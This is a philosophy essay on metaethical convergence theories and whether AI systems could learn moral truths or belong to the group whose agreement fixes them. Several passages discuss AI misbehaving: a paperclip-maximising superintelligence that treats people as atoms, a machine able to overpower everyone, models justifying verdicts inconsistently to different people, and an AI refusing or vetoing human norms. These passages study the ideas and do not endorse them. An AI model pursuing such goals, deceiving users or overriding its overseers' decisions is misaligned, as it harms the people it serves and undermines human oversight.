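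Klenk (2021), in *Pragmatism and Moral Objectivity*, sets out Misak's argument for listening to everyone. Belief and assertion aim at truth, and a true belief is one that experience would not overturn. To form such beliefs, people have to consider all the available evidence, and no one person's experience is all the evidence there is, so everyone's experience counts. People who dismiss the experience of others are therefore failing at something they claim to be doing, which is finding out what is true. Misak can criticise them for this without first proving to them that all humans have equal worth.

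One of Misak's examples is the killing of George Floyd by Derek Chauvin, a Minneapolis police officer who knelt on his neck. The police union may see the killing differently, but she thinks this doesn't make its cruelty a matter of opinion. Inquirers should consider all the evidence, examine the motives behind each side's claims, and ask whether they reach a point where, as Wiggins puts it, "there is nothing else to think".

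*Truth, Pragmatism, and Democracy* imagines King Philo, a devoted reader of Peirce, who protects free speech, consults all his subjects, and changes his mind when they give him good reasons, but makes every decision himself. The paper uses this case to argue that Misak has justified liberal freedoms but not democracy. For moral truth, the case shows that testimony counts as evidence rather than as a vote, so one person's account of what a practice did to her could outweigh the opinion of a large majority who never went through it.

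It is less clear whether this argument covers chickens, which have experiences but can't report them or argue. Klenk sometimes says that the experience of all "experiencers" counts, which would include chickens, and sometimes that the experience of all believers counts, which might not. He also imagines a dispute with people who torment animals and see nothing wrong with it. When these people picture the sum of all experience, they think of many future generations having a great time, while their critics think of many generations of cat lovers. Neither side has special access to that sum. Klenk's pragmatist accepts that if the best possible inquiry led people to believe that animal pain doesn't matter, that would be the best they could do. Many people would take that result as proof that the inquiry had gone wrong.

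### Lost facts, forced agreement and questions without answers

Winston Churchill presumably sneezed some definite number of times in 1945, but nobody will ever find out how many, so there seems to be a truth here that no inquiry would reach. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, Peirce argued that it is rash to call any question unanswerable, since a few years earlier no one had expected to learn what distant stars are made of. His argument works for stars because their light still reaches us, but the sneezes probably left no trace.

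Christopher Hookway, whose view Misak adopts as a partial solution, separates truth from reality. There was a definite number of sneezes, just as a borderline bald man has a definite number of hairs on his head. But someone who is sure the fact is lost has no reason to believe or assert any particular number, because nothing would follow from doing so. An account of what people commit themselves to when they assert something can therefore leave such claims aside.

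Unrecorded crimes are a harder case than sneezes. Suppose a slaveholder beat a man to death in 1750 and left no record of it. Inquiry can still support the general belief that such killings are wrong, but it can't conclude that this man was wronged, because it can't discover that he was killed. Hookway's distinction lets us say that the killing was real. A realist will want to add that the wrong was just as real, whether or not anyone could ever assert it.

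Misak has two ways to deal with agreement produced by accident or pressure. She can say that further inquiry would have overturned it, as Peirce said of the perverse human race. Or she can use Wiggins's qualification and say that if a regime persuades everyone that caste is just, their agreement is not a mark of truth, because the regime explains it.

But people have to judge which explanation is best, and in moral cases they may disagree about that too. Misak writes that the best explanation of her belief that Chauvin's act was cruel, racist and reprehensible is that the act was all three. A sceptic could say that the video and her upbringing explain her belief equally well. Her claim is more convincing for "cruel", which partly describes what he did, than for "reprehensible", which mostly evaluates it. Wright's difficulty in finding anything that an obligation explains arises again here.

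Klenk considers a whole community of racists who count only their own experience. He expects psychological, social and eventually biological processes to frustrate them. That prediction may be right, but Peirce conceded that an arbitrary opinion could last as long as the human race.

Some moral questions may have no answer even in the long run. Peirce did not consider bivalence, the principle that every claim is either true or false, a law of logic. He thought people who look into a question have to hope that it has an answer, but that it may not have one. Misak expects unanswerable questions to be more common in morals than in chemistry, but less common than in matters of taste. If she has $1,000 to give away, there may be no truth about which of Oxfam, the local food bank or Doctors Without Borders she should choose, but it is false that she should give it to neo-Nazis.

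Questions outside ethics may also stay open. Misak doubts that anyone could settle whether fewer people would have caught covid if Boris Johnson had attended the five emergency meetings he missed in spring 2020. But leaving a moral question open is a bigger problem, because people have to act on it. Peirce remarked that if debate never brought two sides to agree, we could say only that they had different aims, and that it would be monstrous for either to condemn the other. If debate never settles the dispute about killing animals painlessly, a convinced vegetarian would have to stop condemning people who eat meat from animals killed that way.

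### Whether every believer has to listen

Rydenfelt, in *Democracy and Moral Inquiry*, attacks the first step of Misak's argument, that believing something commits a person to answering to experience, including other people's. He points out that Peirce's own essay contains counterexamples, since Peirce never denied that tenacious people and followers of authority have beliefs. A religious believer might give up a view only because of a new revelation or another passage in a holy book. Misak concedes that such a person has a genuine belief if stronger reasons could shake it, but those reasons need not include what anyone else has suffered.

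She could insist that only states responsive to everyone's experience count as "beliefs", but Rydenfelt replies that her opponent will then not care about having "beliefs". The fact that believing something means believing it is true doesn't help her either. Perhaps dreaming something also means dreaming that it is true, but it doesn't follow that dreams aim at truth.

In Misak's more modest version of the argument, people should take others' experience seriously *if* they want beliefs that will stand up to experience. She adds that nearly everyone claims to want this. Rydenfelt answers that even if everyone did want it, it would not follow that they ought to. He also thinks the argument relies too heavily on the word "experience". Someone who believes that a fuel burns well expects it to burn when lit, and may find that it doesn't. Misak accepts that moral beliefs don't usually produce such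 predictions, so she widens the notion of experience. But if experience includes everything a belief might respond to, it includes revelation. Rydenfelt thinks no experience counts against a belief until someone accepts a standard by which it counts.

*Truth, Pragmatism, and Democracy* offers a way to avoid the dispute about belief. Even people who don't care about truth have goals, such as staying alive, and they will usually do better if they take advice. This gives a tyrant a reason to listen to doctors and engineers, but much less reason to listen to prisoners whose only evidence is what he is doing to them.

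Rydenfelt's objection seems to succeed against the claim that every believer has to listen, but it doesn't refute the conditional claim that someone who wants moral beliefs that would survive everyone's experience has to find out what that experience is. The conditional claim may be enough for AI learners. A human zealot can refuse to listen, but what a model responds to depends largely on how its developers train it.

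### What could correct an AI learner

Because Peirce treats belief as a habit, we can ask about an AI learner's moral beliefs without first settling whether it is conscious. If a model regularly condemns factory farming and advises people against buying its products, it has the relevant habit. We can then ask what could change this habit, apart from somebody's wish to change it.

Pretraining corrects a network's predictions against text. For beliefs about what people write, this is close to the method of science, because the text stays the same whatever the network predicts. If the network predicts that a planter in 1820 would condemn slavery, training on planters' letters will correct its belief about planters, but not a belief about slavery itself. If every writer in history had approved of slavery, training would never have corrected a network that always predicted approval.

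On the moral question itself, learning from text therefore belongs with the method of authority. It is an unusual case, since no institution chose the doctrine and the authorities constantly disagree. The network picks up moral opinions because they are in the text, so the classification holds even though many of the writers reached those opinions by the a priori method, accepting what they found agreeable to reason.

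Learning from human ratings is a clearer case of authority, at least when the developer writes guidelines and has raters apply them. The developer then repeatedly rewards approved answers and makes contrary ones rare, which is much of what Peirce described, though his account also included terrifying dissenters into silence. If the raters simply pick the answers they like, the method is closer to the a priori one, except that the inclinations belong to the raters rather than the model. Hiring more raters doesn't make the method scientific, because a thousand people who have never been inside a chicken shed may all prefer to hear that the chickens are fine. Ratings would come closer to science if people followed the model's advice first and rated it after living with the results.

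Models can also learn from the results of their own actions, as when a model writes a program and a test shows whether it works. This is the best candidate for the method of science, because no one can make a program work by wanting it to. Suppose that a model runs a farm and believes that a new cage for hens is acceptable because it causes little distress. Measurements of injuries and stress hormones could show that the cage causes a lot of distress, and the moral conclusion would lose its support. But if the model believes that distress in hens doesn't matter, none of these measurements will contradict that belief. Someone, normally the developer, has to decide whether distress lowers the model's score. So learning from results can settle beliefs about means by science, while beliefs about ends still rest on authority, which is a practical form of Rydenfelt's point about standards.

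Peirce's method of tenacity also has a counterpart in AI models. A model's weights usually stay fixed once training stops, so an argument that changes its verdict in one conversation may have no effect on the next. Training a model on its own earlier answers, with no outside check, tends to strengthen whatever opinions those answers already contained. Its answers may include a caveat that it could be wrong, but Peirce gave little weight to doubts that were only written down, and he would have looked for a change in what the model does.

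### The contrast with proof checking

Mathematics is a useful comparison because mathematical beliefs can meet resistance even though no physical object settles whether they are true. According to Misak, Peirce held that a claim of pure mathematics is true because nobody could ever find a case in which it fails.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) in the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof is written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified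 the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also confirmed the result with computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Nobody had to trust Claude, Anthropic or Alpöge to accept the result. The checker tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones, and it would have rejected a bad step even if every mathematician had believed the result. The agreement among the checks is evidence for the result because each check could have failed. An AI learner can therefore have recalcitrant experience, at least in Peirce's broad sense, without having a body or feeling anything.

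A proof checker does not test whether its axioms and definitions are correct. Someone could write an argument in Lean from the premises that it is wrong to cause great pain for small benefits and that factory farming does so. The checker would accept the conclusion that factory farming is wrong. It would also accept a valid argument for the opposite conclusion from the premise that only human pain matters.

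A checker for moral arguments could show that a person's premises contradict each other, which would be a real correction. But Peirce observed in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* that followers of the a priori method already retract opinions that conflict with their other opinions, but resist facts. The checker would make the a priori method more rigorous without turning it into science. This limitation is tolerable in mathematics because people who prefer different axioms can still agree about what follows from each set. In the argument over factory farming, people disagree about the axioms.

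### Second-hand moral experience

Someone might reply that AI learners already have the missing evidence at second hand. Their training text includes memoirs of slavery, letters from prison, and complaints about hospitals and employers. People also learn about most suffering from reports. Most of John Newton's readers had never seen the inside of a slave ship, but his essay gave them evidence against the trade. Misak asks inquirers to take other people's experience seriously, but she doesn't require them to live through it.

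A victim's testimony does not depend on what a model's developer would like to be true, and it can contradict a thousand texts that describe a practice as harmless. But whether it can overturn a moral belief depends on how training uses it. In pretraining, the network becomes better at predicting both a victim's complaint and the sneering reply that follows it, and nothing in the procedure makes the complaint count as evidence against the reply. Someone who read a memoir of slavery only to learn how planters would answer it would not be taking the memoir seriously in Misak's sense. Post-training can give complaints more weight, but the developer decides how much.

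The written record also represents some perspectives much better than others. Slaveholders kept many of the people they enslaved from learning to write, and chickens cannot write. Models learn about chickens from farmers, vets, scientists and campaigners, who disagree about how much a hen minds her cage. If several models learned from the same texts, their agreement may not be independent evidence.

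New complaints could do more. Suppose a hospital uses a model to help decide who gets a kidney, and a patient who was passed over explains what the rule leaves out. Her objection was not in the training text, and no rater selected it. It could work as recalcitrant experience if it reached the people or programs that retrain the model and could change the model's verdict even when the developer preferred the old one. King Philo would pass this test because he changes his decrees when a subject gives him a good reason. A developer would fail it by using such complaints only to train the model to answer them more politely.

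## Agreement among rational or affected persons, and whether AI systems belong to the group

King Philo has to hear his subjects out, but he doesn't need their agreement. Other philosophers hold that a moral claim is true, or a moral rule valid, only if everyone in a certain group would accept it. An AI system that belongs to the group could make a moral claim untrue by refusing to accept it. An AI system outside the group can only predict what the members would accept, so its dissent may just mean that it predicted badly.

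### All rational agents

Michael Smith's group is the largest, since it includes every rational being that could exist. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he tried to reconcile three ideas that seem to conflict: that moral questions have objective answers, that people who judge that they ought to do something are normally moved to do it, and that, as Hume held, nobody acts without a desire, which a belief about the facts cannot supply by itself. It is hard to see why moral judgments move people if they are beliefs, or how they could be correct if they are desires.

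Smith's solution was to treat a moral judgment as a belief about what one would want if one were fully rational. Suppose a woman believes that, if she were fully rational, she would want to visit her sick aunt, but she has no desire to go. A rational person would tend to resolve this mismatch between belief and desire by coming to want the visit. So the judgment can motivate her even though it is a belief, which can be true or false.

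Smith took most of his account of full rationality from Bernard Williams. A fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. As Sobel (1999) explains in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, correct deliberation includes choosing effective means, imagining the options properly, and working out what would count as, say, an entertaining evening. Smith added that the agent must not be depressed or apathetic, and must try to make her desires coherent and justified. Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, gives an example of how this might work. Two people want their friends to flourish but don't care about strangers. They look for a relevant difference between friends and strangers but find none they are willing to defend, so they end up wanting everyone to flourish.

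None of these conditions mentions any specific thing that a rational agent must want. If Smith had counted indifference to suffering as irrational from the start, it would have followed trivially that all rational agents care about suffering.

He then claimed that all fully rational agents would want the same things done in the same circumstances. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, explains why agreement among actual people would not be enough. Imagine that everyone alive wanted only one thing, as much pleasure in the world as possible. They would all agree, but only because of what they happened to want, and if people with a different desire had existed instead, the moral facts would have been different. To rule this out, the group has to include every possible being whose desires would survive rational criticism. In short,

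> Doing A in circumstances C is right only if every possible fully rational agent would want A done in C.

This leaves some room for taste. Smith prefers beer and someone else prefers wine, but both can agree that a person who prefers wine has a reason to go to a good wine bar, because the preference is part of that person's circumstances. Sobel points out that this doesn't work for what the philosopher Allan Gibbard calls ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it in any situation where he likes it. However, he wants not to be cruel even in an imagined situation where he would enjoy cruelty. So rational agents would have to agree on which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then on all the ideals. Part of the dispute over factory farming is of this kind, because many people treat eating chicken as a taste, while vegetarians often treat avoiding it as an ideal.

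### What a better self would advise

Any theory that appeals to an improved self has to avoid the conditional fallacy. A definition commits this fallacy if it depends on what would happen under certain conditions, but those conditions would change the thing it defines. For example, someone who knows little about a disease has a reason to read a book about it, but her fully informed self would not, because she would already know everything in it.

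Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, discusses a case that Smith adapted from Gary Watson. A woman who loses badly at squash is so humiliated and furious that she wants to hit the winner in the face with her racquet. If she were fully rational, she would walk over and shake hands. But the actual player lacks that self-control and would hit her opponent if she went near her, so she should not do what her fully rational self would do.

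Smith's answer was to treat the rational self as an adviser instead of an example to copy. Bearing in mind how angry the actual player is, her rational self would want her to leave the court and calm down. The same change helps with the woman who needs to read about her disease, because a fully informed adviser would tell her to read the book.

Smith has since added the case of a man who cares only about getting pleasure and avoiding pain, and who would get more pleasure over time from eating an apple than a chocolate. His rational self would simply eat the apple. But the actual man can resist the chocolate only by pinching himself, so whether his rational self would advise him to eat the apple depends on how much the pinching hurts.

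An adviser has to accept some facts about a person's psychology and try to correct others. Tubert proposes to draw the line between desires that rest on other desires and those that don't. If someone wants to take the number 5 bus only because she wants to go to the beach, and the bus doesn't go there, the adviser should ignore her desire to take it. Her desire to go to the beach doesn't rest on another desire, so the adviser accepts it. Tubert concludes that such advice depends too much on the person's psychology to provide reasons independent of what she cares about.

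That is a problem for Smith, because a cruel man's basic desires may be cruel. If his adviser takes them as given and wants only to satisfy them, it might tell him how to be cruel effectively. Smith therefore needs the adviser's own desires to come from reason alone, so that a cruel man's adviser and a kind man's adviser would converge on the same advice about the same situation.

### Whether rational agents would converge

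Smith's main evidence in 1994 was that moral argument tends to produce agreement. Some disputes that once looked hopeless have ended, and he expected further progress as people became better at critical thinking and religion lost influence. Sobel replies that many successful moral arguments contained factual and logical mistakes, or were aimed at people in no position to object. Others worked because both sides already shared a moral vocabulary and upbringing, or because the speaker was persuasive for reasons unrelated to the quality of the argument. Smith would need historical cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of good reasoning.

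Even that might not be enough. Hubin suggests that humans could converge because they share a nature or tend to seek consensus with the people around them, and neither explanation would apply to every possible rational being.

He also argues that Smith's conditions could drive people apart. Suppose one person wants a slightly steeper income tax than another. As they learn more and make their desires more coherent, one may become a radical egalitarian and the other a supporter of a free market with hardly any taxes. There may also be two equally good ways of making the same set of desires coherent, in which case there is no single answer to what even one person would want if fully rational. The order in which Firth's observer learned the facts raised a similar difficulty.

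It also isn't always clear why coherent desires are better. Hubin imagines liking strawberries, raspberries and oranges, but not blackberries or tangerines. He could make his desires more coherent by liking all berries and no citrus fruit, but it is hard to say what mistake this would correct.

In *Michael Smith and the Daleks*, Lenman (1999) uses the daleks, aliens from the BBC series *Doctor Who*, as an example of creatures who seem to satisfy Smith's conditions and still reject human morality. The daleks are excellent logicians, but they care most about conquering territory and exterminating everyone who is not a dalek. Lenman sees no reason to expect that more facts or clearer thinking would change what they care about. He thinks humans can still judge the daleks' conduct wrong and justify to one another the decision to stop them, even if no argument would convince a dalek.

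Smith accepted in 1994 that if rational agents did not converge, there would be no normative reasons (considerations that justify an action) and therefore no moral facts. Sobel finds this hard to take seriously, because it would mean that disagreement among rational agents left nobody with any reason to avoid pain. He suggests a weaker version, in which a failure to agree on one thing removes only the reason for that thing. A permanent dispute over killing animals painlessly would then not affect the wrongness of murder. Lenman doubts that people would give up morality even if they accepted Smith's stronger claim and then learned that rational agents don't converge. They would probably go on punishing murderers, which suggests that their moral commitments never depended on convergence.

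Smith now agrees that his original case for convergence fails. He explains why with two invented philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names recall the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Each carefully examines the other's premises, finds grounds for rejecting them that satisfy him, and reaches a coherent position, Shinger as a utilitarian and Shcanlon as a contractualist. To say which of them is an ideal reasoner, one has to know whose premises deserve belief. Smith can't answer that the better premises are those that lead to moral knowledge, because he was using the agreement of ideal reasoners to show that there is anything to know. In 1994 he blamed such disagreement on groupthink or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he never showed how to identify either fault without assuming which conclusion is right.

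His replacement argument begins with what an agent is. Agents form beliefs about how to get what they want and act on them, and some do this better than others, just as some parasites are better than others at living off a host. The best agents reliably do what they have most reason to do, and would still do so in somewhat different circumstances. An agent whose reasons come only from its own coherent desires is less reliable, because it may later want something different and undo its plans. Other agents may also get in its way, unless their desires happen to fit its own or it can dominate them.

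Smith argues that an ideal agent is better conceived as having two further desires. The agent wants all agents to be able to satisfy their desires and to learn how, and it wants not to interfere when they do so. He also supposes that ideal agents live among other ideal agents, so that nobody's success depends on luck or superior force. All possible ideal agents would then converge on these two desires, though they could differ in everything else they want. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) develops these desires into two moral principles that people must weigh against each other. According to the 2024 paper, the principles' content and weight are vague, and people will partly have to settle them by agreeing on social rules.

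Smith counts animals such as magpies, kangaroos and great white sharks as agents, even though they lack the concepts needed to have normative reasons. Chickens would presumably be agents too, so an ideal agent would want them to be able to do what they want. That weighs heavily against keeping them in cages too small for them to spread their wings.

### What one dissenting AI would show

*The Intellectually Modest Criminal*, a paper on Smith's theory, observes that his original condition for moral rightness requires unanimity. A single fully rational AI that did not want suffering reduced would therefore make it false that reducing suffering is right. If Smith's stronger claim that reasons in general depend on convergence is correct, such disagreement would also undermine many reasons unrelated to suffering. Nobody would have to build the AI, because Smith's group includes all possible agents.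 Agreement among actual AI systems would support his theory far less than one dissenter would weaken it, because those systems are a tiny and unrepresentative sample of possible minds.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. In his best-known example, a superintelligent machine has the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It might understand human morality better than any philosopher and still treat people mainly as a source of atoms.

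Bostrom's thesis is compatible with Smith's view because it concerns intelligence, by which Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means. He noted that the thesis could be true even if all fully rational agents had moral motives, since a machine could be extremely good at achieving its goals without being fully rational. Refuting Smith requires the further premise that full rationality involves nothing beyond knowledge, skilled planning and coherent desires, which Hubin and Lenman more or less accept. In 1994 Smith thought that rationality required something more, but he has since conceded that he could not say what it was without presupposing which desires are right.

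On his newer view, the paperclip maker is a defective agent because it lacks the desire to help and the desire not to interfere. This answer is more informative, but it isn't clear that it works. An agent is more secure when others don't want to interfere with it. Its own reluctance to interfere with them protects its later self, but otherwise mostly makes them more secure. A machine that could overpower everyone might accept that an agent in a world of ideal agents would be safer still, but judge itself safe enough already. Smith can reply that the machine's success depends on staying the strongest, whereas an ideal agent's success does not. The machine might consider this a small risk and keep making paperclips.

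Lenman raises another worry for Smith's supporters. If all rational agents would converge, some must end up with values very different from those they started with, and these might be the humans rather than the daleks. If an AI that reasoned much better than any human concluded that reason requires something terrible, Lenman would lose interest in what reason requires, but a follower of Smith would have to consider complying.

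Language models are not fully rational in Smith's sense, so their disagreement doesn't yet count against his view. When a model rejects a moral claim that most people accept, it may have a false belief about the case, or its training may have given it an odd disposition. Researchers would have to rule out both explanations, and then show that the model's reasoning was good without judging it by its conclusion. Smith could not do this for Shinger and Shcanlon.

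### Everyone the matter affects

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas requires a different kind of agreement from a smaller group, the people a norm affects. According to the discourse principle he formulated in *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), a norm is valid only if all of them could approve of it as participants in a practical discourse, a discussion in which people try to settle what to do by giving reasons. For a moral norm, everyone affected must be able to accept the consequences that general compliance would probably have for each person's interests.

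Habermas borrowed his rules of discourse from the legal theorist Robert Alexy. Anyone who can speak and act may take part, question or introduce any claim, and express their attitudes, desires and needs, and nobody may use force or pressure to stop them. Speakers must not contradict themselves, and they may assert only what they believe. No actual meeting fully satisfies these rules, but Habermas thought people presuppose them whenever they seriously argue, because it makes no sense to say "we convinced him by keeping him quiet". As with Misak's argument about belief, a critic can reply that some people talk only to get their way, and so never accept the rules.

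Smith asks what each agent would want after reasoning correctly, which a philosopher could try to work out alone. Habermas thinks no one can do this for everybody else. A hospital manager who designs a rule for allocating kidneys may sincerely imagine herself as a dialysis patient and still get the patient's interests wrong, so patients have to be able to correct her. For the same reason, Habermas would not let a single AI system determine the result privately, even if it knew a great deal about everyone involved.

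Habermas once explained factual truth in terms of ideal agreement too. He gave this up in *Truth and Justification* (1999), because the physical world is independent of people's discussion, so a claim about it can be false however well they justify it. He did not think there was a comparable world of moral facts for a norm to match. In his later view, a norm's rightness consists in deserving everyone's recognition under ideal conditions of justification. So he accepts constitutive convergence about moral rightness but not about factual truth. Suppose the participants in a discussion of factory farming all agreed that hens do not suffer in cages. They could still be wrong. But if they had the facts right and all agreed under ideal conditions that caging hens was permissible, then on his view they could not be wrong about that.

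Habermas ties moral norms to what participants in a discussion could accept, so animals such as hens, which can't take part, fit awkwardly into his theory. He proposed that humans have something like moral duties towards the animals they interact with. T. M. Scanlon's theory has more room for animals. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argued that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject, and he considered letting a trustee object on behalf of a creature that cannot object for itself.

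Scanlon's word "reasonably" also changes how much weight dissent has. Habermas requires that everyone could agree, whereas Scanlon asks what grounds someone would have for refusing. The usual grounds are that a principle would burden that person more than an alternative would burden others. Refusing out of stubbornness doesn't count. An AI system that bore no burdens would have no such grounds, though it might notice burdens on other people that they had overlooked.

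### Whether an AI could take part

Under Habermas's theory, AI systems might qualify to take part in discourse without qualifying to block a norm. The rules of discourse admit anyone who can speak and act, and a language model that writes arguments and uses software arguably does both. The discourse principle, however, gives those affected by a norm the power to block it. A rule about retraining models changes what happens to a model, but it affects the model in Habermas's sense only if the model has interests that the change could harm or serve. Nobody has settled whether any current system has such interests.

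An AI without interests could still raise objections, and the affected people would have to answer any good ones. But if those people could all accept a norm after considering everything the AI had to say, the AI's continued refusal would not make the norm invalid. An AI with interests would be one of the affected parties, so a norm that concerned it would be valid only if the AI could accept it too.

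A company could not easily abuse such a veto by training a model to reject every limit on the company's products. Making a million copies of the model would not help, because agreement in Habermas's sense does not depend on a vote count. Training the model never to give way would not help either, because participants in ideal discourse respond only to the better argument. The harder problem is telling whether a model that refuses is responding to a reason or just repeating what its training rewarded.

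Sincerity raises a similar problem. Habermas thought that people can show their sincerity only through consistent conduct, not by argument. A model that justifies its verdicts differently to different people, as some did in the studies mentioned earlier, has not shown sincerity. Even a consistent model might only be repeating its developer's view, in which case it is unclear whether it believes anything itself.

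The philosopher Shang Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, proposes three conditions for saying that an AI has an ethics of its own. It must be capable of moral reasoning, which includes deriving the principles it should live by as well as applying principles that others provide. It must have moral intentionality, which means intending to do what is right according to those principles. And it must be capable of moral reflection, which means examining its moral framework and revising it when it finds inconsistencies. Lu defines all three by what a system can do and leaves open whether full moral responsibility would also require consciousness.

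Lu compares Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, with the Go program AlphaGo. Observers credited Deep Blue's win to its speed and the evaluation rules that humans had written for it. AlphaGo's successors learned Go by playing against themselves, and professional players began to study moves that the programs had discovered. People found it natural to say that AlphaGo understood something about Go. Lu thinks people would have similar grounds for saying that an AI had its own ethics if it developed principles that nobody had supplied, applied them to new cases, and taught humans something about morality.

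Lu argues that current language models meet none of the conditions because they produce moral judgments by predicting the next token and cannot work out for themselves which principles to follow. The first reason is weak, since Lu defines the conditions by what a system can do, and how a model produces its text should not be enough to rule it out. Lu's point about reflection is stronger. If a model changes its moral answers only because training rewarded different ones, it has not revised a framework for reasons of its own. But praise and punishment shape children's morals too, and people still come to call some of those morals their own. The test seems to be whether the system can later find fault with what it was taught. The comparison with Go is less helpful here, because a win shows that an unfamiliar move was good, and nothing similar shows that an unfamiliar moral principle is correct.

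An AI with its own ethics would be a better candidate for Habermas's discourse, since its assertions could then express what it believes. But having an ethics would not make the AI an affected party, just as a judge from another country may have firm and sincere views about a village's fishing rules without having a stake in them.

### Human beings, as they are or would become

In *Dispositional Theories of Value*, Lewis (1989) ties value to a narrower group, which he calls "we". He defines a value as something that we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. For him, to value something is to want to want it. A smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes the craving would go away desires them without valuing them. Conditions are ideal when people imagine the thing as fully and vividly as they can.

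In Lewis's definition, "we" could mean all of humanity, or just the speaker and people with similar dispositions, in which case groups with different dispositions would have different values. Neither reading requires daleks to agree. Smith (1989), in a paper for the same symposium, noted that the two theories do not compete, because Lewis's concerns value in general and his own concerns rightness. But the two philosophers would respond differently if the hoped-for agreement failed to appear. Lewis thought that ordinary talk about values might require more than human dispositions can supply. Strictly speaking, there would then be no values, but what people are disposed to value would come close enough to deserve the name.

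In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something similar, which he called coherent extrapolated volition, as a goal for a future superintelligent machine. The machine should try to give humanity what it would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had "grown up farther together". In one of his examples, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this, and knows Fred wants the diamond, should give him box B. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to do the same for all of humanity, including for wishes that would change as people learned and matured.

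This has the same structure as the other theories, although he did not offer it as a definition of moral truth. G is all living humans, C is greater knowledge and better character, and R is the process of growing up together. It is also open to Enoch's question about why anyone should idealize people's attitudes before following them.

Yudkowsky expected some extrapolated wishes to conflict, which is why he included the word "coherent". The machine acts only where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree and few people's are strongly opposed. Where the wishes conflict, it leaves the matter to ordinary human decisions. He also wanted the machine to require less agreement to hold back from something than to push humanity towards a particular future. If the wishes agreed on almost nothing, the machine should do nothing and shut down.

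A single holdout therefore does not block a result, although it would on Smith's view. If nearly everyone would object to factory farming once they knew more, a few remaining defenders would not stop the machine from acting against it. If humanity would remain evenly divided, the machine would leave the farms alone. That is cautious with respect to humans, but it does not help the chickens, whose wishes the machine does not extrapolate. They can benefit only if the extrapolated humans care about them.

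On both views, an AI is outside the group unless "we" comes to include it. It can only predict what humans would value or want, much as Kawall thinks people can predict what an ideal observer would think. If an AI condemned something that fully informed humans would value, Lewis would have no reason to say the humans were mistaken. Yudkowsky's machine has to work out what humans would want and act on that, even if its own preferences differ.

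Two AI systems might also predict different results. One of them may have made a mistake about human psychology. Another explanation draws on Hubin's argument that people can make their desires coherent in more than one way. If humanity could grow up in several equally good ways and reach different wishes, both systems might have correctly predicted a possible outcome. Their disagreement would then be a sign that there is no definite fact about "what we would want". Simulations of reflection can help tell the two explanations apart if they vary the path of reflection as well as the starting point.

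People may also come to hold the views that an AI predicts for them simply because they trust it. A prediction that would otherwise have been wrong could then come true, and the AI would seem to have foreseen the result of human reflection.

### Fair principles instead of true ones

Developers have to decide how AI systems should behave long before anyone knows what ideal judges would agree on. Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, concludes that they should look for fair principles that people could endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. His main concern is that some people will otherwise impose their values on everyone else. He doesn't think training AI on large amounts of data about human conduct avoids the problem, because people can be mistaken about what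 they ought to do, and somebody still has to decide whose conduct to include.

Gabriel considers three ways to find such principles. One is to look for beliefs that people around the world already share, for instance about human rights. Another is to ask what people would choose behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or position in society. The last is to combine people's actual views through voting or similar methods.

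Gabriel uses the veil of ignorance to find principles that people with different views can live under together. Like Smith and Habermas, he relies on hypothetical agreement, but he doesn't need the resulting principles to be true or to bind every rational being, so the paperclip maker's dissent would not be a problem for him. A group that agreed on fair principles might still be wrong about morality, and its members could go on arguing about that.

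In *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, Robinson (2023) doubts that hypothetical agreement can get rid of disagreement, and gives the example of self-driving cars. People can dispute whether self-interested people behind a veil of ignorance would choose cars that minimise total harm in a crash and give no special weight to their own passengers. Even those who accept this can deny that it settles how the cars should behave, particularly if most actual people want cars that protect their passengers. Robinson therefore treats agreement as a first step that may remove some of the conflict, and thinks developers need another way to handle the rest.

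Robinson's objection also applies to fairness. Someone who thinks chickens have rights will not consider a procedure fair if only humans take part, while someone who thinks chickens don't matter will see nothing wrong with it. They have to agree on the moral question of what makes a procedure fair before they can use one to get around their moral disagreement.

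## Whether reflection brings different starting points together

Many of these theories rely on reflection to bring the judges to agreement. Smith's 1994 agents make their desires coherent, Yudkowsky's machine works out what people would want if they thought for longer, and Gabriel looks for principles that people could endorse on reflection. For decades philosophers could only guess whether reflection would produce agreement. Some have now turned reflection into a procedure that a computer can run, and AI researchers have had groups of language models discuss moral dilemmas.

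### One person's equilibrium and everyone's

In reflective equilibrium, a person starts from her considered judgments, the ones she makes when she is calm and reasonably well informed and has nothing to gain from the answer. She then revises these judgments and her principles until they fit together. John Rawls gave the method its name in 1971, though Nelson Goodman had already described it for logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow version of the method from a wide one. In the narrow version, she mostly tidies up the judgments she already has. In the wide version, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Rawls doubted that anyone could finish the wide version.

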